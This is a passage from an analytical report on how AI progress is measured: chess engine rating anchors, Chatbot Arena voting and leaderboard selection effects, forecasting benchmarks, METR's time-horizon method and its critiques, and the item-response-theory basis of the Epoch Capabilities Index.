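A uniform cut also leaves the gaps between programs' ratings unchanged. In a May 2000 forum post, *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, Tomic (2000) argued that these gaps were the real problem, because the list rated the best programs too high and the weakest too low. The programs all had similar strengths and weaknesses, so a small advantage in short-range tactics won more games against other programs than it would have won against people. If he was right, the reduction that August corrected the ratings at the top of the list but made those at the bottom less accurate.

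A chess program's rating from games against people depended on which people it played. *Computers vs computers and humans* (Sonas, 2003) describes two tournaments in Argentina in which the program Shredder scored 8.5 out of 10. One field had an average rating of 2445, so the score implies a performance rating of about 2740. The other field averaged 120 points lower, so the same score implies about 2620. Across many events, the strongest computers did worse than the rating formula predicts when they were rated more than 100 points above their opponents, and better than it predicts against players rated above 2600. The shortfall against weaker players may come partly from the human ratings, since human favourites also did worse than the formula predicts.

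The Swedish anchor also set the level of other lists. Graham Banks, who worked on one of them, wrote in the forum thread *Question to the members of the ranking lists* that his group set its level by matching 14 engines to the Swedish list of 24 November 2006. In the same thread, the keeper of another list complained that people read his numbers as human ratings despite his warning, and he considered setting his weakest engine's rating to zero to stop this.

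By then, games against people could hardly correct the anchor. Under the formula, a player rated 2800 should score less than 2% against an engine rated 3500, so a match would be little help in determining whether the engine belongs at 3400 or 3600. A poster in *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)* (2020) guessed that rating gaps between 2600 and 3500 on another engine list were about 1.5 times as wide as human ones. If that also applied to the Swedish list, the rise from 2607 in 2000 to 3502 in 2018 would be worth about 600 human points, or 33 a year instead of 50. Engines moved far beyond the best people under either conversion, but their yearly gain in human rating points can't be stated precisely.

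Hardware complicates the rate further. SSDF estimated that doubling a computer's clock speed added about 70 points. The leading rating jumped from 2935 at the end of 2007 to 3238 a year later, when the leader was a new program on a much faster machine. It stayed within 22 points of that level for the next four years. The timing of SSDF's change of test machines partly explains both the jump and the plateau.

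### When the best engines draw

Rating differences shrink as play approaches perfection. If neither side makes a losing mistake, a chess game ends in a draw, and two engines that always draw with each other get the same rating even if one evaluates positions far more accurately. Nobody can score above 50% against a perfect player, and an opponent who can always draw against that player gets the same rating.

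Suppose one engine wins 3 games out of 100 against another, loses 1 and draws 96. It scores 51%, a lead of 7 rating points. If the testers ignore the draws, it wins 75% of the decisive games, a lead of 191 points. Elo counted a draw as half a win but noted that some theorists preferred to leave draws out because they thought this separated players better.

Testers can also reduce the number of draws by starting games from positions that favor one side, with the engines taking turns playing the better side. The stronger engine might then score 60%, a lead of 70 rating points, even though neither engine has changed. These games make it easier to tell which engine is stronger, but a trend line shouldn't combine rating gaps from these games with those from ordinary games.

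The top rating on the Swedish list gained only 13 points between 2020 and 2023, from 3573 to 3586. More draws may explain part of the small gain, but so could the list's choice of programs and hardware. The ratings alone do not show whether engines had nearly stopped improving.

### Judging moves instead of results

A strong chess engine can serve as a fixed reference for players from different periods. Researchers use it to evaluate each position and measure how much worse the player's move was than the engine's best move. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) applied this method to games from the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s. Players with the same rating made moves of about the same quality in all three periods, so the study found little or no rating inflation.

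This doesn't contradict Sonas, because the data in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* end before most of the growth in FIDE's list, and much of his evidence concerns players rated below 2000. Judging moves can favor players who avoid complicated positions, since they have fewer chances to make mistakes. But unlike ratings based on results, it can detect an improvement that all players share.

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have chosen. These estimates required 58 billion hypothetical game patterns. They rated a human decision as better when it gave up less of the chance of winning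 compared with the program's move.

Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also more often played moves not seen in earlier games, and those new moves became associated with better decisions. The timing suggests that players learned from AI, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in training. Players who memorised the openings that programs play most often would also score well on decision quality, without necessarily playing better later in the game.

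Professional Go ratings might not show such an improvement at all. If every professional gained the equivalent of 50 points, their results against one another would stay the same, but an unchanged Go program would lose 50 points of its lead over them. In Go, AI progress itself raised the human reference level. Comparing programs with the 2016 level shows how far they have moved past the players AlphaGo faced, while comparing them with today's level shows how far ahead they are of people who have studied with them.

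### Chatbots and their voters

Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena, applies the Bradley-Terry model to conversations. A visitor types a question, reads the answers of two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site estimates the strengths of all the models together and converts them to a scale like Elo's. Votes determine only the differences between scores, so the project's published code set the overall level by fixing one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114 points and moving all the other scores by the same amount.

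If the Bradley-Terry model described the votes perfectly, adding a new chatbot would change the gaps between the older ones only by chance. In practice, the visitors and their questions also change, which can shift those gaps. Suppose casual users prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and programmers prefer it 75% of the time. If all the voters are casual users, A leads by 70 points. If programmers later cast half the votes, A wins 67.5% of the time and leads by 127 points, though neither model has changed. If B's score is held fixed, the chart shows this as an improvement in A.

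Developers can also influence the scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on the site and published only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 identical versions and a typical error of 10 points in each score, the best one will appear about 20 points too strong on average. New votes after the release would remove the inflation due to luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version whose style voters like best.

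Llama 4 showed how large that advantage can be. In April 2025, an experimental version Meta had tuned for conversation entered the ranking in second place with 1417 points. The version Meta released came 32nd when the site tested it. A trend line through the site's top scores would have included the experimental model, which the public could not download.

### Forecasters who can use AI

Forecasting tournaments ask people and AI systems for the probabilities of future events, and some of their scores do not depend on the other entrants. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. If someone gives 80% to an event that happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and lower is better. Metaculus, a forecasting website, also uses a peer score:

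peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p among the other forecasters)

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave 80% when all the others gave 60% earns 29 points. If better tools raise the others' forecasts to 75%, the same 80% forecast earns only 6.

In Metaculus's summer 2025 tournament, an AI system from the company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants. This is strong evidence that it could compete with experienced people. But the human entrants could also consult chatbots, so the ranking does not compare AI with unaided forecasters.

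ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty. In October 2025, the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 0.101 for the best language model. The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which would close the gap in about 15 months. The human score came from a 2024 round, so this assumes that superforecasters stay at their 2024 level.

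People with AI help may do better than that. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 991 participants a language model designed to help with forecasting, and these participants were about a quarter more accurate than a control group with a simpler model. Most participants were not superforecasters, who may gain less. But if AI help lowered the superforecasters' score from 0.081 to 0.071, language models improving at the same pace would need almost two years to catch up. The experiment doesn't show how many experienced tournament forecasters use AI, and neither does a ranking that lists only names and scores.

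### Winning more and being better

Any rating based on wins measures how thoroughly a player dominates its opponents, and a small advantage can be enough to dominate them. The best chess engines no longer lose to people, largely because they don't make the clear mistakes that lose games. If a program wins every game, its record is the same whether it is somewhat or vastly better than its opponents. A rating can therefore rise by several hundred points without an equally large advance in understanding.

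Defenders of ratings can answer that winning is the ability being measured. Chess players differ in calculation, memory and judgement of positions, but all of these serve to win games, whereas a mathematics test only samples what its designers want to know about. This reply is sound for claims about results. Under the same conditions, if the rating curve fits, a 100-point gain improves the odds as much at 3000 as at 2000. The two gains may still have taken different amounts of effort or insight, and move quality is better evidence of how much the play has improved.

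The reply is much weaker for chatbots, because people don't use them to win votes. Suppose two models always solve the user's problem, but one explains the solution slightly more clearly. If ten out of eleven voters choose the clearer model, it leads by 400 points, although both are almost equally useful.

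## METR's time horizon, measured in human working time

Unlike a chess rating, METR's measure of AI performance has a natural unit. It is expressed in minutes and hours of human working time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the working time a skilled person needs. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes. METR does not count the time the AI itself runs.

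In a summary of the paper, METR (2025) explained that working time is a sensible measure of difficulty because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together the many steps of a task than with any single step. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and cannot repair its mistakes. It then has about a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task. Halving its error rate to 0.5% per step would give it the same chance of finishing a 138-step task, which is twice as long.

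### From timed attempts to a horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's public data by two Berkeley statisticians, gives the clearest account of the calculation. Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the test that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering. A task might be to write a working function or train a classifier. People and AI systems get the same instructions, and the same automatic scorer checks whether they succeeded.

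METR usually times about four software engineers on each task and defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If two engineers finish in 1 hour and 4 hours, the task's length is 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. Two hours is one doubling away from each result, which suits a chart on which every doubling takes up the same space. METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks (about 66), for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure for those.

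Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time and *p* is the chance of success. α reflects the system's strength, and the slope β determines how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. This is the logistic curve from the invented example at the start of the report, with the logarithm of human time in place of the test's difficulty.

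The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is one half. The left side of the formula is then zero, so log₂(t) = α / β. At the 80% horizon, the system succeeds four times for every failure, and the left side is ln 4, or 1.39. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 5 hours and a slope of 0.6. Each halving of the task's length adds 0.6 to the left side, so reaching 1.39 takes 2.3 halvings, which puts the 80% horizon at about 1 hour.

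| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 38 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour 15 minutes | 77% |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 65% |
| 5 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 35% |
| 20 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 14% |

According to the fitted curve, the system in the table completes about one in seven tasks that take people a full working week and fails about one in seven that take 38 minutes. It has a 99% chance of success on tasks that take about 90 seconds. Someone who can check the result and try again may care about the 5-hour figure, but the 90-second figure is more useful when a mistake would be serious. The 90-second figure is also the least certain, because it assumes that the curve keeps its shape far from the middle.

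The 80% horizon depends on the slope as much as on the strength. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes when METR first tested it, the highest at the time. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's 80% horizon as 27 minutes, about the same as older models. Together these imply a slope of about 0.4. With the slope of 0.6 from the example, the 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes, and the model would have looked like an advance on both measures.

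METR's original method fits a separate slope to each AI system. In a research note for METR, Alexander Barry tried a single slope for all systems and found that it predicted unseen results better. Nguyen and Fithian found the same in eleven of twelve tests. With a single slope, every system's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so a system can't lead on one and tie on the other. Part of the difference between Opus 4.5's two rankings may therefore be due to noise in its slope.

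Running a system more often on the same tasks reduces this noise less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the system either succeeded every time or failed every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. A system that fails a task once will usually fail it again, so ten runs of one task provide much less information than one run each of ten tasks. The tasks also fall into 79 families of similar problems, and METR gives less weight to each task in a large family so that no single kind of problem dominates the result.

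### Three values for one model

METR has revised its estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, although the model itself did not change. The first estimate was 289 minutes, which AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an early January podcast episode with a METR researcher, rounds to 4 hours and 50 minutes. The estimate was 320 minutes by the end of that month and later fell to 293.

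The first revision came with Time Horizon 1.1, for which METR added longer tasks, removed some flawed ones, and moved its tests to Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. Changing the tasks changes the point at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had estimated before, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. It left out models that were no longer available, models that had been far behind the best when they came out, and very old ones such as GPT-2, which would have needed different software to be tested.

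The second revision corrected an error in the statistical model, which METR (2026) mentions in its February progress report. This time the tasks and recorded successes stayed the same, and only the fit changed.

At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, an increase from 289 to 320 minutes equals about 16 days of progress, and the fall from 320 to 293 equals about 14. Neither revision matters much for this model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results, lists the original and current versions separately, so readers can avoid mixing values from the two. Avoiding this matters more for a trend than for a single model, because a revision that lowers the old models' horizons and raises the new ones' makes progress look faster even if each change is small.

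The margins of error are far larger than these revisions. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a difference of 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. METR can find the top of a model's range only if the suite has enough tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Its estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, but Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. David Rein, the METR researcher on the podcast, had urged the same caution, writing that METR meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

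### Whose working time it is

People differ in how much they get done in an hour. An engineer who wrote a program can often repair it much faster than an equally able engineer who has to read the code first. METR's task lengths are the times that generally skilled programmers take. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR recognised that an expert in the task's field could be much faster, by as much as ten times according to one estimate.

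If the reference people were ten times faster on every task, every AI horizon would be a tenth as long. A horizon of 40 hours, or a working week, would become 4 hours, or half a working day. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI systems would reach any given horizon a year later. The doubling time wouldn't change, because dividing every value by ten lowers the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

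People can also get faster, for example with better tools. The next table follows a hypothetical AI system whose horizon starts at 1 hour, measured against METR's kind of tester, and doubles every 3.6 months. The last column applies if the specialists halve their working times every year.

| Month | Against hired engineers | Against specialists ten times faster | Against specialists who keep getting faster |
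|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 12 | 10 hours | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| 24 | 102 hours | 10 hours | 2.5 hours |

Against the improving specialists, the horizon doubles 2.3 times a year instead of 3.3, because their improvement cancels one doubling each year. The measured doubling time lengthens from 3.6 months to about 5. The AI system reaches a 1-hour horizon after 12 months against the fixed specialists and after 17 against the improving ones. The first section's rule that the slope of a gap is one slope minus the other applies here because both kinds of progress are straight lines when working time is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

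METR's chart matches the first column. METR measures each task's length once and keeps it for every later model, so the chart shows how AI systems improve relative to people as they were when METR timed them. That is the right choice for measuring AI progress by itself, but someone deciding in 2028 whether to give a job to an AI system or to a specialist with that year's tools would need the last column.

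Even for one fixed group of people, the recorded task lengths are uncertain, because they come from a handful of attempts or an expert's judgement. METR's calculation treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. If the error on every task were in the same direction and as large as the typical difference between two people, it would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from about 2 to 11 hours.

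Part of the error consistently makes tasks look shorter than they are, because METR counts only successful human attempts. Suppose two of four engineers finish a task in 2 hours and the other two give up after 6. The recorded length is 2 hours, although half of the engineers would have needed more than 6. ErnestScribbler's analysis took failed attempts into account and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. At the current rate of progress, that would move each crossing date one to two months earlier.

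ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR had stronger engineers attempt the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short compared with those for short tasks. This bias could change the doubling time, but it cannot be tested with the available data. If the engineers were twice as fast for every tenfold increase in recorded task length, a rise in the AI horizon from 1 hour to 10 would have been a rise from 1 hour to 20 if the same group of people had timed every task, and the true doubling time would be 2.8 months instead of 3.6. METR could settle this by publishing which people attempted which tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data.

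### Equal multiples, unequal steps

On METR's chart, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are tenfold increases. The formula is likewise based on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by fitting a flexible curve to the relation between human time and difficulty.

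They found that the relationship between human working time and difficulty for AI systems is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes them 2 minutes. An AI system therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

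The formula shows roughly how much this matters. With a slope of 0.6 and difficulty rising in a straight line, a system with a 3-minute horizon would solve 12% of the 30-minute tasks. If difficulty rises only a fifth as fast between 3 and 30 minutes (a figure chosen for illustration), the same system would solve 40% of them. A gain of 10 percentage points would then raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30.

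To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, repeating this until they had tested on every family. Both models predicted better than the straight line on all twelve scoring measures. Most of the gain came from six AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these systems fall outside METR's original margins of error. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the finding matters much more for interpreting results from the GPT-4 era than those from 2026.

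Nguyen and Fithian's most surprising result partly supports METR's chart. One of their models also gives each AI system a single ability score that makes no reference to minutes. When they rescaled those scores to fit METR's axis, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and better than the model's own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line fit seems to have measured ability well by accident, because it uses each system's results on all the tasks and the flat stretch covers only some of them. If so, the trend line represents ability well on a logistic scale, but its labels are wrong between 2 and 30 minutes. This doesn't settle whether the exponential shape is a fact about capability, since a different scale could bend the line.

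Nobody knows whether the relation stays straight beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect it to. If it had a second flat stretch between, say, one week and one month, AI horizons would rise rapidly across that range without a matching gain in ability. A steep stretch would make horizons stall while the systems kept improving.

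Human time also predicts difficulty much less well outside software. METR found only a weak relation between the two when it tried the method on video understanding, and Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon for AI in general would need a relation that holds across many kinds of work, but so far only software tasks have shown a strong one.

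### Tasks that differ from jobs

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin rejects the measure almost entirely, saying it is hard to identify anything of substance that it shows. His two main objections are to the tasks and to the people whose working times it uses.

His case against the tasks relies largely on METR's own account of how they differ from real work. An automatic scorer has to judge every solution, which favours tasks with little room for interpretation. None of the tasks requires working with or competing against other agents. Few require conserving a limited resource, and very few punish a single mistake. Lee makes a milder version of the same point, that in real workplaces tasks depend on other tasks and other people, goals change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

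METR's original paper lists these limits, and METR published a separate note on the limitations of time horizons in January 2026, but many people who share the chart leave them out. If a job allows no mistakes, the 99% horizon may be the relevant one, and in the example above it was 90 seconds, compared with a headline figure of 5 hours. Company data show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, while a horizon of a working week and a slope of 0.6 would imply about 90% on METR's kind of task.

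Witkin also objects that METR timed very few people and drew them from a biased sample of its researchers' own peers. The sample is certainly small, with about four attempts per task. If METR's testers were uniformly slower or faster than other engineers, all the horizons would be wrong by the same factor, but the doubling time would still be right. The objection therefore seriously weakens a claim such as "AI can do five hours of an engineer's work". It does much less to weaken the claim that the time horizon has been doubling every few months, unless the bias changes with the length of the task, which ErnestScribbler could not rule out.

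Witkin's conclusion that the chart shows almost nothing goes too far. METR gave the same tasks to successive AI systems, and the systems of 2026 complete tasks that those of 2023 almost always failed, however fast the engineers worked. But the chart can't establish how much of a real job those tasks represent. Witkin cares most about this question because people so often cite the chart as evidence that AI will soon replace office workers.

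### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

By early 2026, METR was calling even its enlarged task suite nearly saturated. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

The exponential trend continued on tasks with a checkable answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article that draws on press reports about the update, states that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. The reports give a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, which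 would mean an eightfold increase in a year. METR's 2025 estimate of seven months would mean a little more than a threefold increase.

The new result fits the old series reasonably well. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have reached 46 hours seven months later, when Astra came out. Astra's result was a working week, or about 40 hours. This is only a rough check, because the two models' figures come from different sets of tasks and the margin of error for Opus 4.6 was so wide.

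The human reference has become weaker as the tasks have become longer. METR had valid timings for 71% of the tasks in the earlier suite, but Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. The reason is probably cost, since four engineers could spend up to 160 hours in total attempting a single 40-hour task, and METR could use only the successful attempts.

Errors in the estimates have little effect on the trend if every estimate is wrong by the same factor, but they matter more if they grow with task length. Suppose the estimates are right for 10-hour tasks but twice too high for 40-hour ones. An AI system that appears to go from 10 hours to 40 has then really gone from 10 to 20. At a measured doubling time of 3.6 months, the apparent rise takes 7.2 months. Only one real doubling happens in that time, so the true doubling time is 7.2 months. ErnestScribbler's finding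 that the doubling time is stable within 10% does not rule out such an error, because a long trend across many older tasks can be robust while its newest part is not. The most valuable new human data would therefore be a few timed attempts at the longest tasks, to check whether the error grows with task length.

METR also included tasks that need judgement, chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works well where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to questions like which research direction to pursue. Progress on checkable tasks might therefore carry over only partly to the rest of a researcher's work.

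In one of the new tasks, AI models had to design evaluations of AI systems that METR could use, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

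METR rated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from a year earlier, when it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". The model's work was apparently still not good enough for METR to adopt. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread like a normal technology, welcomed the more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work, and said that a fuller understanding would need much more research.

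These results can't extend the line on the time-horizon chart. "Clearly below" and "borderline above" are grades on an ordinal scale, so they have no doubling time. There are also too few tasks to show how fast models are improving at judgement in general. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify. Such tasks could still give a crossing date, such as the day METR's researchers first adopt an evaluation that an AI model designed. For that date to mean the same thing in later years, METR would have to keep some of the old designs and grade them again, because researchers who see better proposals every year may raise their standards.

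## The Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale built from changing benchmarks

METR's time horizon works well only for software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers more subjects because Epoch AI, a research organisation, calculates each model's score from its results on many benchmarks. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The reference levels are other models and the benchmarks they took, and both change as new results come in.

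### Joining benchmarks through shared models

No single benchmark could measure the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In the results that Epoch AI collected, GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 at its high setting solved 91% of OTIS Mock AIME and 27% of the lower tiers of FrontierMath. GSM8K was too easy to show much improvement after GPT-4, while FrontierMath would have been too hard to distinguish the models of 2023 from one another.

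Some models have taken two of these tests, and their scores show how the tests compare in difficulty. GPT-4o mini solved 91% of the school problems and 7% of the competition problems. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 82% of the competition problems and 17% of FrontierMath. These overlapping results let the index compare GPT-5 with Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023 that solved 17% of the school problems, without testing Llama 2-7B on FrontierMath. Llama 2-7B scores 98 points on the index, 52 fewer than GPT-5.

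The set of benchmarks keeps growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, used 38 benchmarks and 179 models. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes an index of 41 benchmarks, and its *Included benchmarks* now lists 59, with 264 models. Most models have scores on only a few benchmarks. The paper had 1,324 scores, which covered less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

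### From scores to capability

The index uses a formula from item response theory, which researchers developed for education so that they could compare students who had sat different exams:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates slightly stronger models from slightly weaker ones. This is the logistic curve from the first section with discrimination added. Turned round, it gives a model's capability relative to the benchmark:

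C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

If α is 1, a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 88% is 2 units above it, so the two are 3 units apart. If α were 2, the same scores would put them 1.5 units apart.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4 points). In WeirdML, models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks. ARC-AGI is the set of grid puzzles described earlier.

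| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (α = 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (α = 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a model needs about 35 more ECI points, compared with about 13 on ARC-AGI. Scores tend to rise slowly with capability (low discrimination) when a benchmark's questions vary widely in difficulty, because models then get a few more answers right at every level of capability.

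The same gain on the index therefore multiplies a model's odds of success by different factors on different benchmarks. Five points multiply the odds by 1.5 on WeirdML and by 2.9 on ARC-AGI. In the Rasch model, the simplest kind of item response theory, all questions have the same discrimination, so a gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on each of them, as with chess ratings. The ECI lacks this property because it allows for differences in discrimination between real benchmarks.

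Epoch AI uses a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best reproduce all the recorded scores. The current version also gives a range of plausible values for each one. Before this step, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for lucky guesses and known errors in the tests. For example, the first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its lower-tier problems. If 57% was the highest possible score, a score of 40% is adjusted to 70%.

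Item response theory normally works with individual questions, but the ECI uses each benchmark's average score because many developers publish nothing more detailed. The result therefore depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

### What the anchors fix

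As with chess ratings, adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change any prediction. Neither does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Someone therefore has to choose the scale's zero and unit.

The founding paper gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a gap of 0.84 units became 20 points, and one unit equals about 24 points. The next table converts some of the paper's scores at this rate and compares them with an early edition of the index.

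| Model | Founding paper | Converted to points | Early edition of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.40 | 120.2 | 119.9 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 125.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 146.7 | 144.3 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's in the paper and 19% higher on the index. Neither percentage measures how much better GPT-5 is, because each depends on the zero point chosen for its scale.

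The last two columns differ because the two editions used different sets of scores. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, any new result can change the estimates for all the models, even those with no new results. If several new models solve much of a benchmark that had seemed extremely hard, its estimated difficulty may fall, and older models then get less credit for the few questions they solved. The 2.4-point difference for o3 equals about two months of progress at the paper's average rate of 0.55 units, or 13 points, a year.

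The anchors' scores are fixed, so the index always rises by 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, or nearly 18 points a year. New data can change only how other periods compare with this one. Suppose a new fit reduced the gap between the anchors from 0.84 units to 0.70. One unit would then equal 29 points instead of 24, so if the gap between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at 0.21 units, it would grow from 5 points to 6. Because their scores are fixed, the anchors have no margin of error, and every other model's margin describes its position relative to them.

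### How much the assumed curve matters

Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale. The equal spacing comes from the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty into a score. Epoch AI uses the conventional logistic curve, but other curves have a similar S-shape. The Gompertz curve, for example, rises quickly from 0% and approaches 100% slowly, and its mirror image does the opposite.

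| Link function | Gain from 27% to 50% | Gain from 50% to 73% | Apparent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.99 | 0.99 | Steady |
| Gompertz | 0.64 | 0.79 | Speeding up |
| Mirror image of Gompertz | 0.79 | 0.64 | Slowing down |

The units differ between rows, so only the comparison within each row matters. If a benchmark's best score rises by 23 points a year, from 27% to 50% and then to 73%, whether capability grew steadily depends on which curve is used.

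Real scores do little to settle the choice between logistic and Gompertz curves. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted both to the best scores on five benchmarks over time, and neither fitted clearly better on any of them. These curves plot scores against time rather than capability, but the result shows how hard it is to tell the two shapes apart with seven to ten records per benchmark.

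The choice of curve matters most near 0% and 100%, where many of the links between benchmarks lie. For example, GPT-4o mini links the school problems to the competition problems with scores of 91% and 7%. With a discrimination of 1, those scores make the competition problems 4.9 units harder. If the model had solved 4% of them instead of 7%, the gap would be 5.5 units. The index has many other links between these tests, so one unlucky score has less effect than this, but a wrong curve would distort all the links.

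The spacing between models on the index depends on the assumption that all benchmarks share one curve shape, differing only in position and steepness. Item response theory can estimate different shapes for different benchmarks, but if each benchmark could have any rising curve, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

The broad upward trend doesn't depend much on this assumption. Models' ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their simple ranks, so a chart of ranks would look much the same. But such a high correlation can't show whether finer features of the trend, such as a sudden doubling of models' gains, are real. If gains doubled halfway through a series, the scores would still have a correlation of 0.99 with the ranks.

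### Benchmarks made for the models they test

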